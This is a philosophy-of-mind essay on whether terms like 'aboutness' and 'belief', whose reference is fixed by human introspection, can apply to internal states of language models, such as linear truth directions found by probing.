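# Fixing reference to mental content in systems that cannot introspect

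## Two questions about mental content: what the term means and what a state is about

A belief that snow is white is about snow, and a fear of dogs is about dogs. Philosophers call this property of thoughts *intentionality*, or aboutness, and often explain it by pointing to thoughts and experiences that people notice in themselves. Researchers who study the insides of artificial neural networks now use similar vocabulary, writing that a network represents the truth of a sentence, or that it believes one thing while it outputs another. A network may be unable to notice or report such states, so it is unclear whether the philosophers and the researchers are describing the same property.

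Work on "truth directions" in large language models, the networks behind chatbots, gives an example. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, gave the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and recorded the numbers it computed internally at the final full stop. They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones using those numbers alone. The probe classified simple statements about cities almost perfectly from layer 4 of 32 onwards. Researchers describe such models as encoding truth along a direction. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) goes further and credits earlier work with showing that models represent whether a statement is factual even when they generate the wrong answer.

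Suppose someone now asks the model whether anything inside it is registering that the sentence is true, which Poulis and colleagues did not try. The model might produce a remark about Paris or a general paragraph on how language models work. Either answer could be unrelated to the direction. The researcher claims that the state exists and is about truth, although the model has reported nothing about it.

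This raises two questions, and answering one does not answer the other. The general question is what property "represents" and "believes" refer to when a researcher applies them to a network, and whether it is the property philosophers have in mind when they discuss human thought. The particular question is whether this state, if it is about anything, is about truth or about something else that happens to correlate with truth in the test sentences.

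Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recount a dispute over what a mental term means. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a model's internal states and described the work as extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann replied that a state can carry information without being a belief, and that to be a belief it must also drive behaviour that suits its content. More accurate classifiers would not have ended the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what a belief is.

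### Intentionality, content and vehicle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines intentionality as the power of minds and mental states to be about, or to represent, things, properties and states of affairs. Intentions to act are only one kind of state that has it. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874 and held that all mental states, and nothing else, have intentionality. He was puzzled that the object of a mental state need not exist. A reader can admire Sherlock Holmes, for example, although no one can kiss a man who does not exist.

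The encyclopedia's human example is Ava, who believes that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a Socialist. The *content* of her belief is that Jospin is a Socialist. She could have hoped or feared the same thing, so the content is distinct from the attitude she takes to it. Her belief is a state inside her, but part of what makes it that belief is a connection to Jospin. He may be hundreds of miles away, and she may never have seen him in person.

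Something in Ava also has to carry this content, presumably a pattern of activity in her brain. Philosophers call this carrier the *vehicle*. People can know what Ava believes without knowing which pattern carries the belief. With a network, researchers can read off the candidate vehicle number by number, but they have to work out its content.

Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" for both vehicles and contents. Williams and colleagues observe that it sometimes means a component of the model, such as a neuron or a direction (a vehicle), and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve, positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge (a content). They call something a representation when its function is to encode information about things outside the system and so to guide behaviour. Such a state is a *tracking representation*. It does not follow from this definition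 that every tracking representation also has intentionality in the sense that Ava's belief does.

Words have content too, but the encyclopedia explains it differently: sentences and pictures are about things because people use them to convey their thoughts. A sentence a model prints might be about Paris simply because people use English to talk about Paris. That would not show whether any state inside the model is about Paris.

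### Activations and directions

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The network computes a list of numbers for each token, and each layer in turn reads the list and adds to its values. These numbers, the model's *activations*, change with every input, unlike the weights, which the network learned in training. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the list has 4,096 entries, so the activations for one token at one layer form a vector h, a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Poulis and colleagues used the vector at the last token because the network can draw on the whole sentence by that point.

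A *direction* in this space is a second list of 4,096 numbers, w, in which only the proportions matter. To find how far an activation vector lies along the direction, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products:

w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

Researchers call the direction a feature when this score rises and falls with some property of the input, and they usually assume that the network uses the difference. Finding a direction can take very little data and computation. *Correctness Is a Direction* computes one as a mean displacement over fifty labelled examples and applies it with a single sum of the kind above. Researchers look for directions because single neurons often don't correspond to single properties. Early studies of image classifiers found units that seemed to encode red or vertical edges, but many researchers now think that larger networks represent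 each property as a direction spread over many neurons, with a great number of these directions almost at right angles to each other. A single direction may also be too simple a picture. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of small language models, found that as the share of facts the model could not produce rose, one axis captured less of what a full linear probe could read.

Calling a direction a truth feature is a claim about its content, and that claim can be wrong even when the scores look excellent. Poulis and colleagues applied a probe they had trained on plain statements to negated ones. Between layers 4 and 10, it ranked them almost exactly backwards, placing true statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" below false ones. A direction that tracked whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of the word "not", would produce the same pattern.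 The problem went away in the middle layers. So at layer 7, for example, the researchers had a definite vehicle, but it would have been a mistake to read its content as "this statement is true".

### Fixing reference before knowing the nature of a thing

The general question, what "represents" refers to, looks harder because there is no agreed theory of aboutness. But people have often referred to a thing long before they had a theory of it. Water is the standard example. In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke (1972) pointed out that people first identified water by its feel, appearance and perhaps taste, and that scientists only later discovered that it is H2O. He argued that a liquid with the same look and feel but a different structure would be "fool's water". The look and feel helped people pick out the substance but did not define it.

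*Reference-fixing* means settling what a term picks out. Kripke imagines a somewhat artificial ceremony in which someone defines gold as the substance that all, or almost all, of the items over there are made of. The items fix what the word refers to, and scientists then have to find out what they have in common. The phrase "almost all" lets speakers later exclude a few lumps of fool's gold. The procedure can also fail. If the sample turns out to be a mixture, speakers may decide that there are two kinds of gold, or they may give up the word.

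An *ostensive definition* defines a term by pointing to examples. In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) describes a speaker who points to a glass and says that this liquid is called water. Something then counts as water if it is the same liquid as most of what the speaker's community calls water, including the contents of the glass. If the glass contains gin, the speaker does not want the definition to stand. For Putnam, being the same liquid is a theoretical relation, and it may take any amount of scientific work to establish whether it holds. He imagines a planet where the lakes contain a different liquid, XYZ, which nobody in 1750 could have told apart from water. An English speaker of that year might well have called XYZ "water", but on Putnam's view would have been mistaken, because the word already referred to H2O. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) adds that experts may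 be mistaken too, since later investigation might reverse even the most certain verdict.

An ostensive definition needs clear examples, which are called *paradigm cases*. Negative examples can also help. Soames's *Knowledge of Manifest Natural Kinds* allows a stipulation for the word "green" that refers both to paradigm items that are green and to paradigm items that are not, but leaves open how far this extends to words like "gold" and "water".

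According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), it is highly controversial whether the arguments based on the water story show that kinds have essences or simply assume it. *Water is not H2O* disputes the assumption that the kind ordinary speakers have in mind corresponds to a chemical kind. Both worries also apply to aboutness, because the examples people point to in their own minds may have no single nature in common. Neither worry undermines the story's more modest claim that a speaker can refer to something while knowing very little about what it is.

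Kripke's remarks on light are even closer to the case of networks. People identified light by the visual impressions it gives them, but there would still have been light if everyone had been blind. So a thing can exist even where the way people pick it out is unavailable. Aboutness might be like light in this respect, or it might be more like pain, which many people think could not exist without someone feeling it.

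### Three ways of not introspecting

*Introspection* is access to one's own current states that does not depend on observing one's own behaviour or outputs. A *self-report* is a statement about one's own states, whether or not it rests on introspection. Williams and colleagues note that the early studies of self-knowledge in language models measured only the accuracy of self-reports, so they could not distinguish direct access from inference. "Cannot introspect" can mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse.

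The system may have no introspective access to the state. People judge depth partly by comparing the slightly different images in their two eyes, but they don't notice the comparison. An image classifier with a unit for vertical edges is plausibly in the same position, since the unit responds to the picture and nothing in the network has to respond to the unit's activity as a state of the network.

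A system may also have access to its own states but no way to report them. A patient who wakes during an operation under a muscle relaxant may be fully aware of being in pain but unable to move to show it. Similarly, a network's later layers might register something about its earlier ones, but the network might be able to print only "true" or "false", or training might have led it to answer every question about its inner states with a stock denial. Whether any such network exists is an open question.

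A system may also report a state without having access to it. Someone who has been snapping at colleagues all morning may conclude that he is angry, and say so. He may well be right, but he inferred it from his behaviour, as his colleagues did. Language models are well placed to do something similar. Williams and colleagues report a warning from the philosopher Robert Long that models have a great deal of information about systems like themselves that does not come from introspection. A model whose training text included papers on truth directions could correctly state that it has one, but it might produce the same sentence if it had none. Some later experiments try to control for this, for instance by checking whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs does.

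The model's failure to report its truth direction is therefore only weak evidence that it lacks access to that direction, since it could have access that never reaches the output. A fluent and accurate answer would not have established access either.

The philosopher who defines aboutness and the researcher who trains the probe can both introspect, but the network perhaps cannot. Some definitions, such as that of the philosopher Angela Mendelovici, point to examples of aboutness that people notice in themselves, so whoever gives the definition has to introspect. These definitions may or may not require introspection in every system that the word applies to. If people fix the reference of "aboutness" by pointing to examples in their own minds, can the word apply to states of a network that cannot introspect? If it can, what evidence could show what those states are about?

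## Defining aboutness by pointing to examples noticed in introspection

Mendelovici (2018), in *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality*, treats aboutness as a phenomenon that needs explaining, rather than as something theorists postulate to explain behaviour. She therefore has to identify the phenomenon for her readers before she offers a theory of it. She defines intentionality ostensively, as the feature that people, in paradigm cases, sometimes notice introspectively in themselves and feel tempted to describe with words such as "about", "of", "represent" or "saying something". Woodward, in *Primer, proposal, and paradigm*, a review essay on the book, places this definition between metaphors such as "directedness", which tell a reader too little, and definitions in terms of truth, behavioural success or the posits of cognitive science, which assume too much.

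When someone looks at a rose, the experience has a felt quality, lasts for some time and presumably involves activity in the visual parts of the brain. It also seems to be *of* a rose, and Mendelovici uses "the feature" to refer to this last property. If her examples turned out to share no such property, the definition would fail in the same way that Kripke's naming ceremony fails when the sample of gold is a mixture.

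The words "in paradigm cases" and "sometimes" mean that people need to notice the feature in some clear examples, but not every time it occurs. "In ourselves" refers to the speakers who introduce the word. Someone can attend to her own thoughts, settle what "intentionality" refers to, and then ask whether a bat or a computer has the same feature.

The definition appeals to how people are tempted to describe their mental states, so the descriptions can be loose. In *Consciousness and Intentionality*, Mendelovici and Bourget (2018) put such verbs in quotation marks, as when they write that a thought "says" that grass is green. They add that an experience can seem to be about a cup even if no cup is there. They explain content in the same way, as whatever people are tempted to describe as what a mental state "says" or is directed at.

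### Superficial character and deep nature

Most people can tell whether they are thinking that grass is green or that snow is white, even though they have no theory of what thinking is. Mendelovici calls what they know in such cases the state's *superficial character*, the features that characterise it as the particular state it is. Its *deep nature* is what it really is, metaphysically. Stratman (2021), reviewing *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality*, lists some candidates for what an intentional state is: a tracking relation to things in the world, a relation to an abstract object or a set of possible worlds, or an intrinsic state of the person. The distinction is similar to that between water's look and taste and its chemical structure.

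Mendelovici uses superficial character to test theories of deep nature, even though it does not reveal deep nature. A theory of what aboutness is should predict which contents people represent in particular situations. People can compare the prediction with what they find when they introspect, and with the part the mental state plays in their reasoning and behaviour. She argues, for example, that tracking theories predict the wrong contents for colour experiences.

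Her project therefore uses introspection twice, first only to locate a phenomenon and later to provide evidence about exactly what people represent. The second use is much more demanding, and a critic can accept the definition while doubting that introspection can provide such evidence.

### Why standing beliefs are not among the examples

Mendelovici and Bourget choose thoughts and visual experiences as their paradigm cases. By thoughts they mean the states people are in while they are thinking something. They leave out *standing beliefs*, which people have even when they aren't thinking about them. For example, Ava still believes that Jospin is a Socialist during dreamless sleep, but there is nothing for her to notice then. They hold that a term defined by pointing to examples should, when possible, rest on the most immediately observable ones.

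The choice of paradigm cases matters because introductions to the subject often begin with beliefs. On the account Mendelovici and Bourget favour, what people call a standing belief is at most a disposition, such as a disposition to have certain thoughts when they become relevant. They argue that a disposition to do something differs in nature from doing it. The thought that monkeys like bananas is a paradigm case of intentionality, but a disposition to have that thought differs in nature from it, so the word "intentionality" plausibly does not apply to the disposition. They accept that the disposition plays many of the roles people associate with belief, and that their definition is a terminological choice. If they had counted standing beliefs among the paradigm cases, they would probably have classified the same dispositions as intentional states whose aboutness derives from that of conscious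 thoughts.

Philosophers who give consciousness a central place in their theories of aboutness disagree about whether standing states have intentionality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), John Searle and Declan Smithies hold that at least some do, while Galen Strawson, David Pitt and Mendelovici deny that any do.

Because the definition relies on examples noticed in introspection, it also excludes much of what people would ordinarily call the content of a conscious thought. Mendelovici and Bourget imagine someone who remarks that the properties of experience "supervene" on physical properties. When a colleague asks what she means, she explains that possible worlds with the same physical properties also have the same properties of experience. She was not thinking about possible worlds when she made the remark. She had only what they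 call a "gisty" sense of the idea, which is the thought's immediate content. She grasped the full definition, the thought's reflective content, only when she stopped to work it out. Since introspection of the original thought reveals only the gist, they conclude that she did not, in their sense, intentionally represent the rest.

Stratman objects that he can believe all day that he has to pick up his daughter from school at three o'clock, and the belief can guide what he does, though he thinks about it only now and then. If the belief is intentional only while he is thinking about it, its intentionality must repeatedly start and stop, and he finds it mysterious what could cause this. Mendelovici and Bourget's remarks about dispositions suggest a reply. One lasting disposition produces several brief thoughts, and it isn't strange that thoughts begin and end. This doesn't answer Stratman's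 other objection, that most of a person's beliefs and desires would turn out not to be genuinely intentional.

This point bears on claims that a network believes something. Levinstein and Herrmann require a belief to drive behaviour that suits its content, and a standing human belief can do that for years without being one of Mendelovici's paradigm cases. Showing that a state in a network passes this test therefore does not yet show that it has aboutness in Mendelovici's sense. But on her view the same is true of Ava's belief while Ava sleeps, so this gap would not by itself distinguish networks from people.

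### Brentano on inner perception

Brentano had already used something like this method in 1874, although scholars disagree about what he was doing with it. Kriegel points out in *Brentano's Concept of Mind* that Brentano endorsed six ways of separating the mental from the physical, and that intentionality was only the third on his list. Brentano also held that all mental phenomena, and nothing else, are objects of *inner perception*, the awareness people have of their own mental life. He relied on this when he first introduced the subject matter of psychology.

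Kriegel's solution is to treat Brentano's concept of the mental as a concept of a natural kind, like that of water. Inner perception fixes the concept's reference. The mental is whatever has the same underlying nature as the phenomena people encounter through inner perception, and that nature is intentionality. In support, Kriegel notes that Brentano sorts mental phenomena by the way they are directed at their objects. Judgements present something as true or false, emotions and desires present something as good or bad, and a state such as visualising a smiling octopus does neither. Kriegel compares this to the classification of birds. All birds have feathers, but differences in DNA separate one species from another, which is a reason to think that DNA belongs to the nature of birds and feathers do not.

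One might object that intentionality can hardly be a hidden nature if people can find it by inner perception. Kriegel concedes that this makes the comparison with H2O imperfect, but replies that, for Brentano, it still takes empirical study to discover which feature, among those people are aware of, unifies the mental.

Mendelovici applies the same procedure to intentionality itself. As Kriegel reads Brentano, awareness of one's own mind fixes the reference of "mental", and inquiry then discovers intentionality. In Mendelovici's book, introspection fixes the reference of "intentionality", and its nature is still to be found. Kriegel finds it plausible that people's conception of the mental is anchored in introspective encounters with certain phenomena, and he adds that they may later accept mental states that nobody can introspect. The examples that anchor a word settle what kind of thing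 it refers to, and that kind can include things that nobody encountered in the same way.

Textor (2017), in *Brentano's Empiricism and the Philosophy of Intentionality*, reads Brentano as using introspection to convey what the mental is, not as offering necessary and sufficient conditions for it. On this reading, Brentano thought that some concepts, such as blue and the mental, cannot be broken down into simpler ones, and that people can grasp them only by perceiving instances. He therefore listed many examples, including hearing a sound, doubting, expecting and feeling despair, so that readers would recall such states and attend to them. Phrases such as "direction toward an object" then help readers pick out the right feature. Textor compares these phrases to a wine taster's question about whether you get hay in the nose. The wine contains no hay, but the question may help you notice something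 in the taste that you would otherwise have missed.

Textor also imagines Franz, who knows all the physical facts about mental acts but has been so absorbed in studying brain scans that he has never paid attention to his own mental life. When he finally does, he notices a property for the first time. Textor argues that Franz could not have acquired the concept of the mental from the scans or from any definition.

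These two readings conflict less than they seem to, because Kriegel is concerned with what the word applies to and Textor with what it takes to understand it. Brentano thought that nobody could make the concept of red clear to a blind man, but a tomato can be red without being able to see. Similarly, if Textor's Brentano is right, a network with no awareness of its own states could not properly grasp the concept of aboutness, however well it wrote about the topic, but some of its states might still be about something. Brentano himself would not have allowed for this, since he held that inner perception reaches every mental phenomenon, but the method does not require that further claim.

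### Other ways of saying what the word means

Textor shows that ordinary grammar can't identify intentional states as the ones that are "of" something. An infection can be of the ear, and in digestion something is digested, but neither process has intentionality. Wondering who will win the Premiership is intentional, yet it isn't naturally described as being "of" anything. Thoughts, unlike infections, can be of things that don't exist, such as Pegasus, but Textor thinks that adding this makes the notion of intentionality more puzzling and does not explain it.

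In the 1950s Roderick Chisholm proposed a more careful criterion, based on the logic of the sentences people use to report mental states. Neither "Ava is looking for an honest politician" nor its negation implies that there is one. "Ava believes that Jospin is a Socialist" leaves open whether he is. And even if she believes this and Jospin is the tallest man in the room, she may not believe that the tallest man in the room is a Socialist, since she may not know who that is. Chisholm suggested that such features distinguish sentences about psychological phenomena from the sentences needed to describe everything else.

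This criterion is attractive because anyone can apply it without looking inward. But it tests sentences, and some sentences that aren't about mental states also pass. "It is likely to rain tomorrow" leaves open whether it will rain. The number eight is necessarily even, and eight is the number of planets, but the number of planets is not necessarily even, so one cannot freely swap two expressions for the same thing. Textor considers Chisholm's replacement insufficient and credits the philosopher Anthony Kenny with showing this in 1963. Applying the criterion to networks raises another problem, because it presupposes that people already have sentences reporting what a system believes or seeks, and whether researchers are entitled to such sentences is the point in dispute.

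Another option is to define intentionality by the role that beliefs and desires play in everyday explanations of what people do. Belief then becomes a central case, and an observer can look for the same pattern in an animal or a machine. The drawback for Mendelovici is that this definition may pick out something other than the feature people notice in themselves. Stratman reports that Mendelovici denies that intentionality alone plays the roles people often attribute to it. Building those roles into the definition would make her claim false by definition, without anyone having examined it.

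Intentionality can also be defined as a posit of cognitive science. This definition covers early visual processing and tacit knowledge of grammar, and it gives researchers evidence they can share. But Mendelovici and Bourget think the scientific notions either rest on tracking and functional roles or refer to something that is nothing over and above them. It is a substantive question whether people notice the same thing in introspection. If psychologists someday dropped representations from their theories, it would still seem to people that their thoughts are about things. This is a good reason to keep the definitions separate, at least at the outset.

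A clear standard would be to count a state as intentional if it can be true or false, or can refer to something. This fits beliefs well. It fits wanting a beer less well, because a desire can be satisfied or frustrated but not true or false. It also has trouble with thoughts about Sherlock Holmes, who does not exist to be referred to. Mendelovici's co-author David Bourget has tended to prefer a related definition, on which intentionality is a relation to propositions that can hold whether or not the proposition is true. He and Mendelovici note that this may or may not pick out the same thing as the ostensive definition. Bourget's definition also assumes that intentionality is a relation to a separately existing content, which Mendelovici's own theory denies. Under his definition, she would have to conclude that there is no intentionality, but she wants to say that people have misunderstood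 its nature.

### Whether the examples pick out a single feature

Pointing to examples can fail even if everyone involved is sincere, because any example has many features and pointing to it does not settle which one is meant. Philosophers call this the *qua problem*. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's 2016 definition of consciousness shows one way of dealing with it. He gives positive examples, such as sensory experiences and vivid emotions, and negative ones, such as unfelt bodily processes and knowledge that a person is not currently thinking about. He then defines consciousness as the most obvious feature that the positive examples share and the negative examples lack. This works only if such a feature exists and stands out from any rivals, and the audience can recognise it in the examples.

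Mendelovici's examples may not share a single feature of the right sort. Thoughts about politics and experiences of roses are very different states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Loar and Adam Pautz hold that consciousness alone provides aboutness only in perception and other sensory states, while other philosophers think it also does so in many thoughts. If Loar and Pautz are right, thoughts and visual experiences get their aboutness in different ways. The definition could still work, since both might have the same property, but introspective resemblance alone could not then show that the examples have one underlying nature.

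Another worry is that the examples share more than one property. Steiner (2019), in *Untangling the Knot of Intentionality*, distinguishes a state's being directed at an object from its having content, both of which are called intentionality. A thought about Paris usually seems to have both properties, so pointing to the thought does not pick out one rather than the other. Mendelovici's sample descriptions suggest both too, since "of" suggests an object and "saying something" suggests a content.

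Consciousness is another feature that the definition could pick out instead of aboutness. Mendelovici and Bourget define consciousness ostensively too, as the salient feature of states such as pains and visual experiences that people naturally describe with terms like "what it's like". Visual experiences therefore serve as examples in both definitions, so the wording has to direct attention to a different feature in each. Perhaps it does, since most people would agree that the vividness of an experience of a cup differs from its being of a cup. But if the two features were identical, as Mendelovici believes, both descriptions would pick out the same property, and people might never realise it.

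Mendelovici's definition includes no negative examples, but some could help. Digestion and ear infections would be safe choices, and they would correct someone misled by grammar. The unnoticed processes of early vision or the activations of a neural network would be much less safe. Schwitzgebel can use unconscious states as negative examples because he is defining consciousness, but using them to define aboutness would assume that nothing outside consciousness has it. Using them as positive examples would be just as arbitrary. The definition is more useful if it leaves these cases undecided, although researchers then can't determine from the examples alone whether a truth direction is about anything.

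The audience condition is the easiest to meet, at least among people, because readers who have thought about an absent friend have the examples they need. A system that cannot introspect could not check the examples for itself, although the word "aboutness" might still apply to it.

### Whether the definition decides the theory in advance

Mendelovici holds that all intentionality is identical to a kind of consciousness. Stratman objects that her definition seems to guarantee this. She picks out intentionality by examples that are all conscious, then excludes standing beliefs because they differ from the examples, so her theory counts only conscious states as intentional. A critic may feel that the disagreement is merely verbal, because people who count beliefs as intentional mean something different by the word than she does.

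Stratman develops the complaint with philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that behave and function exactly as humans do but have no conscious experience. If intentionality is identical to consciousness, zombies have no intentional states. He doubts that creatures without intentional states could answer questions, tell stories or find their way around, as zombies must if they function like humans. He acknowledges that Mendelovici could reply that zombies use non-intentional representations, such as states that track their surroundings. But he thinks this reply works only because her definition has already separated intentionality from the ordinary explanation of behaviour.

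The complaint is partly right. Whether standing beliefs fall within the category does depend on the choice of examples, as Mendelovici and Bourget concede. But the definition does not guarantee Mendelovici's theory, because it does not specify what the noticed feature is. If the aboutness of conscious thoughts consisted in their tracking things in the environment, the word "intentionality" would apply to any state that tracked things in the same way, conscious or not. A philosopher who believes this can accept the whole definition. Mendelovici's theory therefore depends on further arguments that what people notice in themselves is neither tracking nor functional role.

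The dispute is also not merely verbal if both sides are talking about conscious thoughts. Mendelovici and Bourget write that they disagree with the standard view about the nature of conscious intentionality, and that they can accept most of what cognitive scientists hold about nonconscious representation. Two people might agree on every fact about the visual system and still disagree about what it is for a conscious thought to be about grass. They would be disagreeing only about words if they accepted the same account of the thought and argued only over whether to call the visual states "intentional" as well.

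### Errors in introspection

Brentano thought that introspection, in the sense of observing one's own mental states as they happen, is impossible. If someone is calm enough to study his anger, for example, it has already begun to fade, so attending to the anger changes it. Brentano relied instead on inner perception, which accompanies a mental state without any effort to attend to it. As Textor explains, people can afterwards recall the state and attend to it in memory. This avoids the interference, but memory can be wrong, and the recalled state has just passed. Recall is probably still good enough for defining aboutness. Someone who remembers being furious with a colleague may misjudge how furious he was, but he is unlikely to be mistaken in thinking that his anger was directed at someone.

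Careful observers also disagree about what they find. Mendelovici argues that when you look at a white page, your experience contains only one quality related to whiteness, which is both what the experience feels like and what it represents. Woodward looked at the corner of his office, where two white walls meet a white ceiling. The light from the window made each surface look slightly different, so he saw many gradations of white, but he also saw all three surfaces as the same colour. He concludes that the experience involves whiteness in two ways, as varying shades present in it and as a uniform colour that it represents. Introspection has not settled which of them is right, even in this simple case.

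Still, they agree that the experience presents the walls as white, which is all the definition needs. People can identify aboutness even when they disagree about the finer structure of an experience. The disagreement is a bigger problem for Mendelovici's use of introspection to test theories, which depends on those details.

The argument about colour has the same weakness. Mendelovici and Bourget claim that when people see red they represent a vivid, striking and warm quality. But people's visual states track something like a disposition to reflect light at wavelengths around 650 nanometres, which is not vivid or warm. The two are therefore different, and a tracking theory attributes the wrong content. A defender of tracking can reply that red is the reflectance property and that introspection fails to reveal this. Mendelovici and Bourget answer that one can always rescue a theory by supposing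 that people are mistaken, and that the reply is unconvincing without independent evidence of a mistake.

Pautz, reviewing *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality*, thinks this answer is too strong. Mendelovici concedes that people plausibly represent the round shape of a tomato by tracking it. If so, it may be simplest to suppose that they represent its colour in the same way, which gives the defender a motive beyond wanting to save the theory. Pautz agrees that tracking theories fail, but he suspects that more empirical arguments are needed to defeat them. His doubt does not affect the definition, because someone who is wrong about what redness is can still notice that her experience seems to be of something red.

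## Whether the definition reaches states that nobody can introspect

Suppose that Mendelovici's definition succeeds, so that "intentionality" refers to a feature people notice in some of their own thoughts and experiences. Call this feature F. An argument about networks can then run as follows:

1. "Intentionality" refers to F, whatever F turns out to be.
2. A state of a network therefore has intentionality if and only if it has F.
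3. Whoever introduces the word has to notice F in herself, but the things the word applies to need not notice anything.
4. So a network could have states with F even if it could not notice or report them.
5. The definition does not specify what F is, so finding out whether a particular network state has F requires a theory of F.

The argument removes the inability to introspect as a reason to deny that networks have intentional states, but it gives no reason to think they have any.

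### Testing the steps

Step 1 assumes that the examples share one relevant feature, which may be false. Step 2 relies on some standard for when two states share F. Mendelovici and Bourget require a state to be the same in nature as the paradigm cases, but any two states differ in some way, so somebody has to say which differences matter. Ice and steam are both water, though they behave very differently. A paper map and a map on a screen can both be maps of Paris despite their different materials. A pattern of numbers on a chip is unlike activity in a brain, but this difference excludes the network only if being biological is part of F.

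Step 3 separates how people find F from what F is, as Kripke did when he said that there would still have been light if everyone had been blind. The definition therefore does not require a system to introspect F in order to have it, but a theory of F might. According to higher-order theories of consciousness, a mental state is conscious only if the person also represents herself as being in it. If F is a kind of consciousness and one of these theories is correct, a network that does not monitor its own states cannot have F. This would be a discovery about F that does not follow from the definition alone.

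Kriegel describes a weaker requirement in *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*. He lists it as a common commitment of philosophers who base aboutness on experience that a conscious state presents what it does *to someone*. This requires a subject, though the subject doesn't have to attend to the state. Someone absorbed in a film sees the actors without thinking about her seeing. It is unclear what the subject would be in a network.

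Step 4 follows from step 3. Mendelovici and Bourget, who defend the consciousness-based view, go further and allow that a person's brain might contain conscious states she is unaware of, just as she is unaware of her neighbour's.

One objection to step 5 is that nobody needs a theory to recognise that other people have thoughts. People also recognised water in unfamiliar lakes long before chemistry, because nothing else around looked and tasted the same. Other people resemble us in their behaviour, brains and upbringing, so they very probably have F, whatever it is. A language model resembles us mainly in the text it produces, so its case is closer to that of Putnam's XYZ, which only seemed to be water. To tell whether a model has F, researchers need a theory of F, or at least a sign of F that they have good reason to trust outside the human case.

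### If F is a matter of function or information

If F consists in carrying information about something, playing a certain causal role, or both, a network without consciousness could have states that are about things in exactly the sense that a person's thoughts are. Experiments that measure what a direction responds to and what it does in the network would be direct evidence about F. They would not settle the matter immediately, because a particular direction might not meet all the requirements of the correct theory.

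Mendelovici and Bourget think this outcome can be ruled out. Their argument against tracking relies on colour, as described above. They also argue that causal role does not fully determine content. Suppose people think in an inner language and the content of its sentences depends only on which sentences cause which others. They argue that this fixes at most the logical relations between contents, such as one sentence entailing another. But many different assignments of content have the same logical relations.

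Suppose an inner name *m* stands for Mars, an inner name *v* stands for Venus, and a predicate *R* is true of Mars and false of Venus. Now suppose we reinterpret *m* as standing for Venus and *v* as standing for Mars, and swap the two planets in what *R* and every other predicate apply to. "*m* is *R*" is still true, because *m* now stands for Venus and *R* now applies to Venus. "*v* is *R*" is still false, and every other sentence also keeps its truth value. If we make the swap in only one possible world, every sentence keeps its truth value in every world, so all the entailments remain the same. The causal pattern therefore cannot settle whether a thought is about Mars or Venus, and with enough swaps the contents could differ enormously.

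The natural reply is that Mars, not Venus, causes people to use *m*. This reply adds tracking to causal role, and Mendelovici and Bourget answer that the combined theory inherits the problem with colour. Their case against the functional outcome as a whole therefore depends on the colour argument. Even Pautz, a sympathetic critic, thinks that argument needs more empirical support, so the functional outcome is still possible.

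The definition is also compatible with a central role for consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on phenomenal intentionality notes that aboutness might come from consciousness while consciousness consists in tracking or causal role. If so, a network with the right organisation would have both consciousness and aboutness, and it would be a mistake to assume from the start that the network was not conscious.

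### If the examples share no single feature, or nobody can identify it

"Intentionality" might turn out to cover two different properties, just as "jade" turned out to cover two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and people went on using the word for both. Steiner distinguishes being directed at an object from having content. If the paradigm cases share both properties, researchers should ask about each separately, because a network state might have content that can be correct or incorrect without being directed at a particular object. Whether such a state "really" has intentionality would then be a question about how to use the word, like whether nephrite is really jade.

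The paradigm cases might also be linked only by overlapping similarities. In that case, there would be nothing further to discover about whether a network state belongs with them. People would have to decide how far to extend the word, and could reasonably decide differently for different purposes.

F might also be a single feature whose nature nobody can find out. A network state would then have F or lack it, but no experiment could show which. Researchers could still measure what the state tracks and causes, but they could not claim to have measured what philosophers notice in themselves, and sceptics could not claim that the network lacks F. Current disagreement among philosophers does not show that F's nature is impossible to discover, since people also disagreed about heat before they understood it.

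### If F comes from consciousness

*Phenomenal intentionality theory* is the view that all aboutness is, or derives from, the aboutness of conscious experience. Kriegel describes it as a theory of where aboutness first enters the world. Tracking theorists think it enters with a certain kind of causal or informational relation and then spreads to things such as paintings and traffic signs. Phenomenal intentionality theorists think it enters with conscious experience and spreads from there.

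The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three claims, which have very different consequences for a network that is not conscious:

| Claim | What it holds | A network that is not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Every intentional state consists in conscious states | Has no intentional states |
| Moderate | Every intentional state consists in conscious states or gets its content at least partly from states that do | Could have them, but only with derived content |
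| Weak | Some intentional states consist in conscious states | Could have them in some unrelated way |

Mendelovici holds the strong view, which relatively few philosophers share. Most defenders of the approach accept at least the moderate view, so the encyclopedia treats that view as the theory itself and the weak claim as a watered-down version. Many people who think experience is a kind of representation are committed to the weak claim, which implies nothing about networks.

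These claims concern only actual intentional states, so a defender of the moderate view can allow that some merely possible creature has thoughts unconnected to consciousness. But a network that someone has actually built would be a counterexample if it lacked consciousness and had F independently of anyone's experience. The arguments for the view come mostly from human cases, so they provide limited assurance that no such network exists.

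### Three ways of inheriting content

On the moderate view, the main question is how a state with no experience of its own could get its content from states that have experience. Philosophers developed their answers mainly to account for people's beliefs during sleep and their unconscious processing, and these answers lead to different conclusions when applied to machines.

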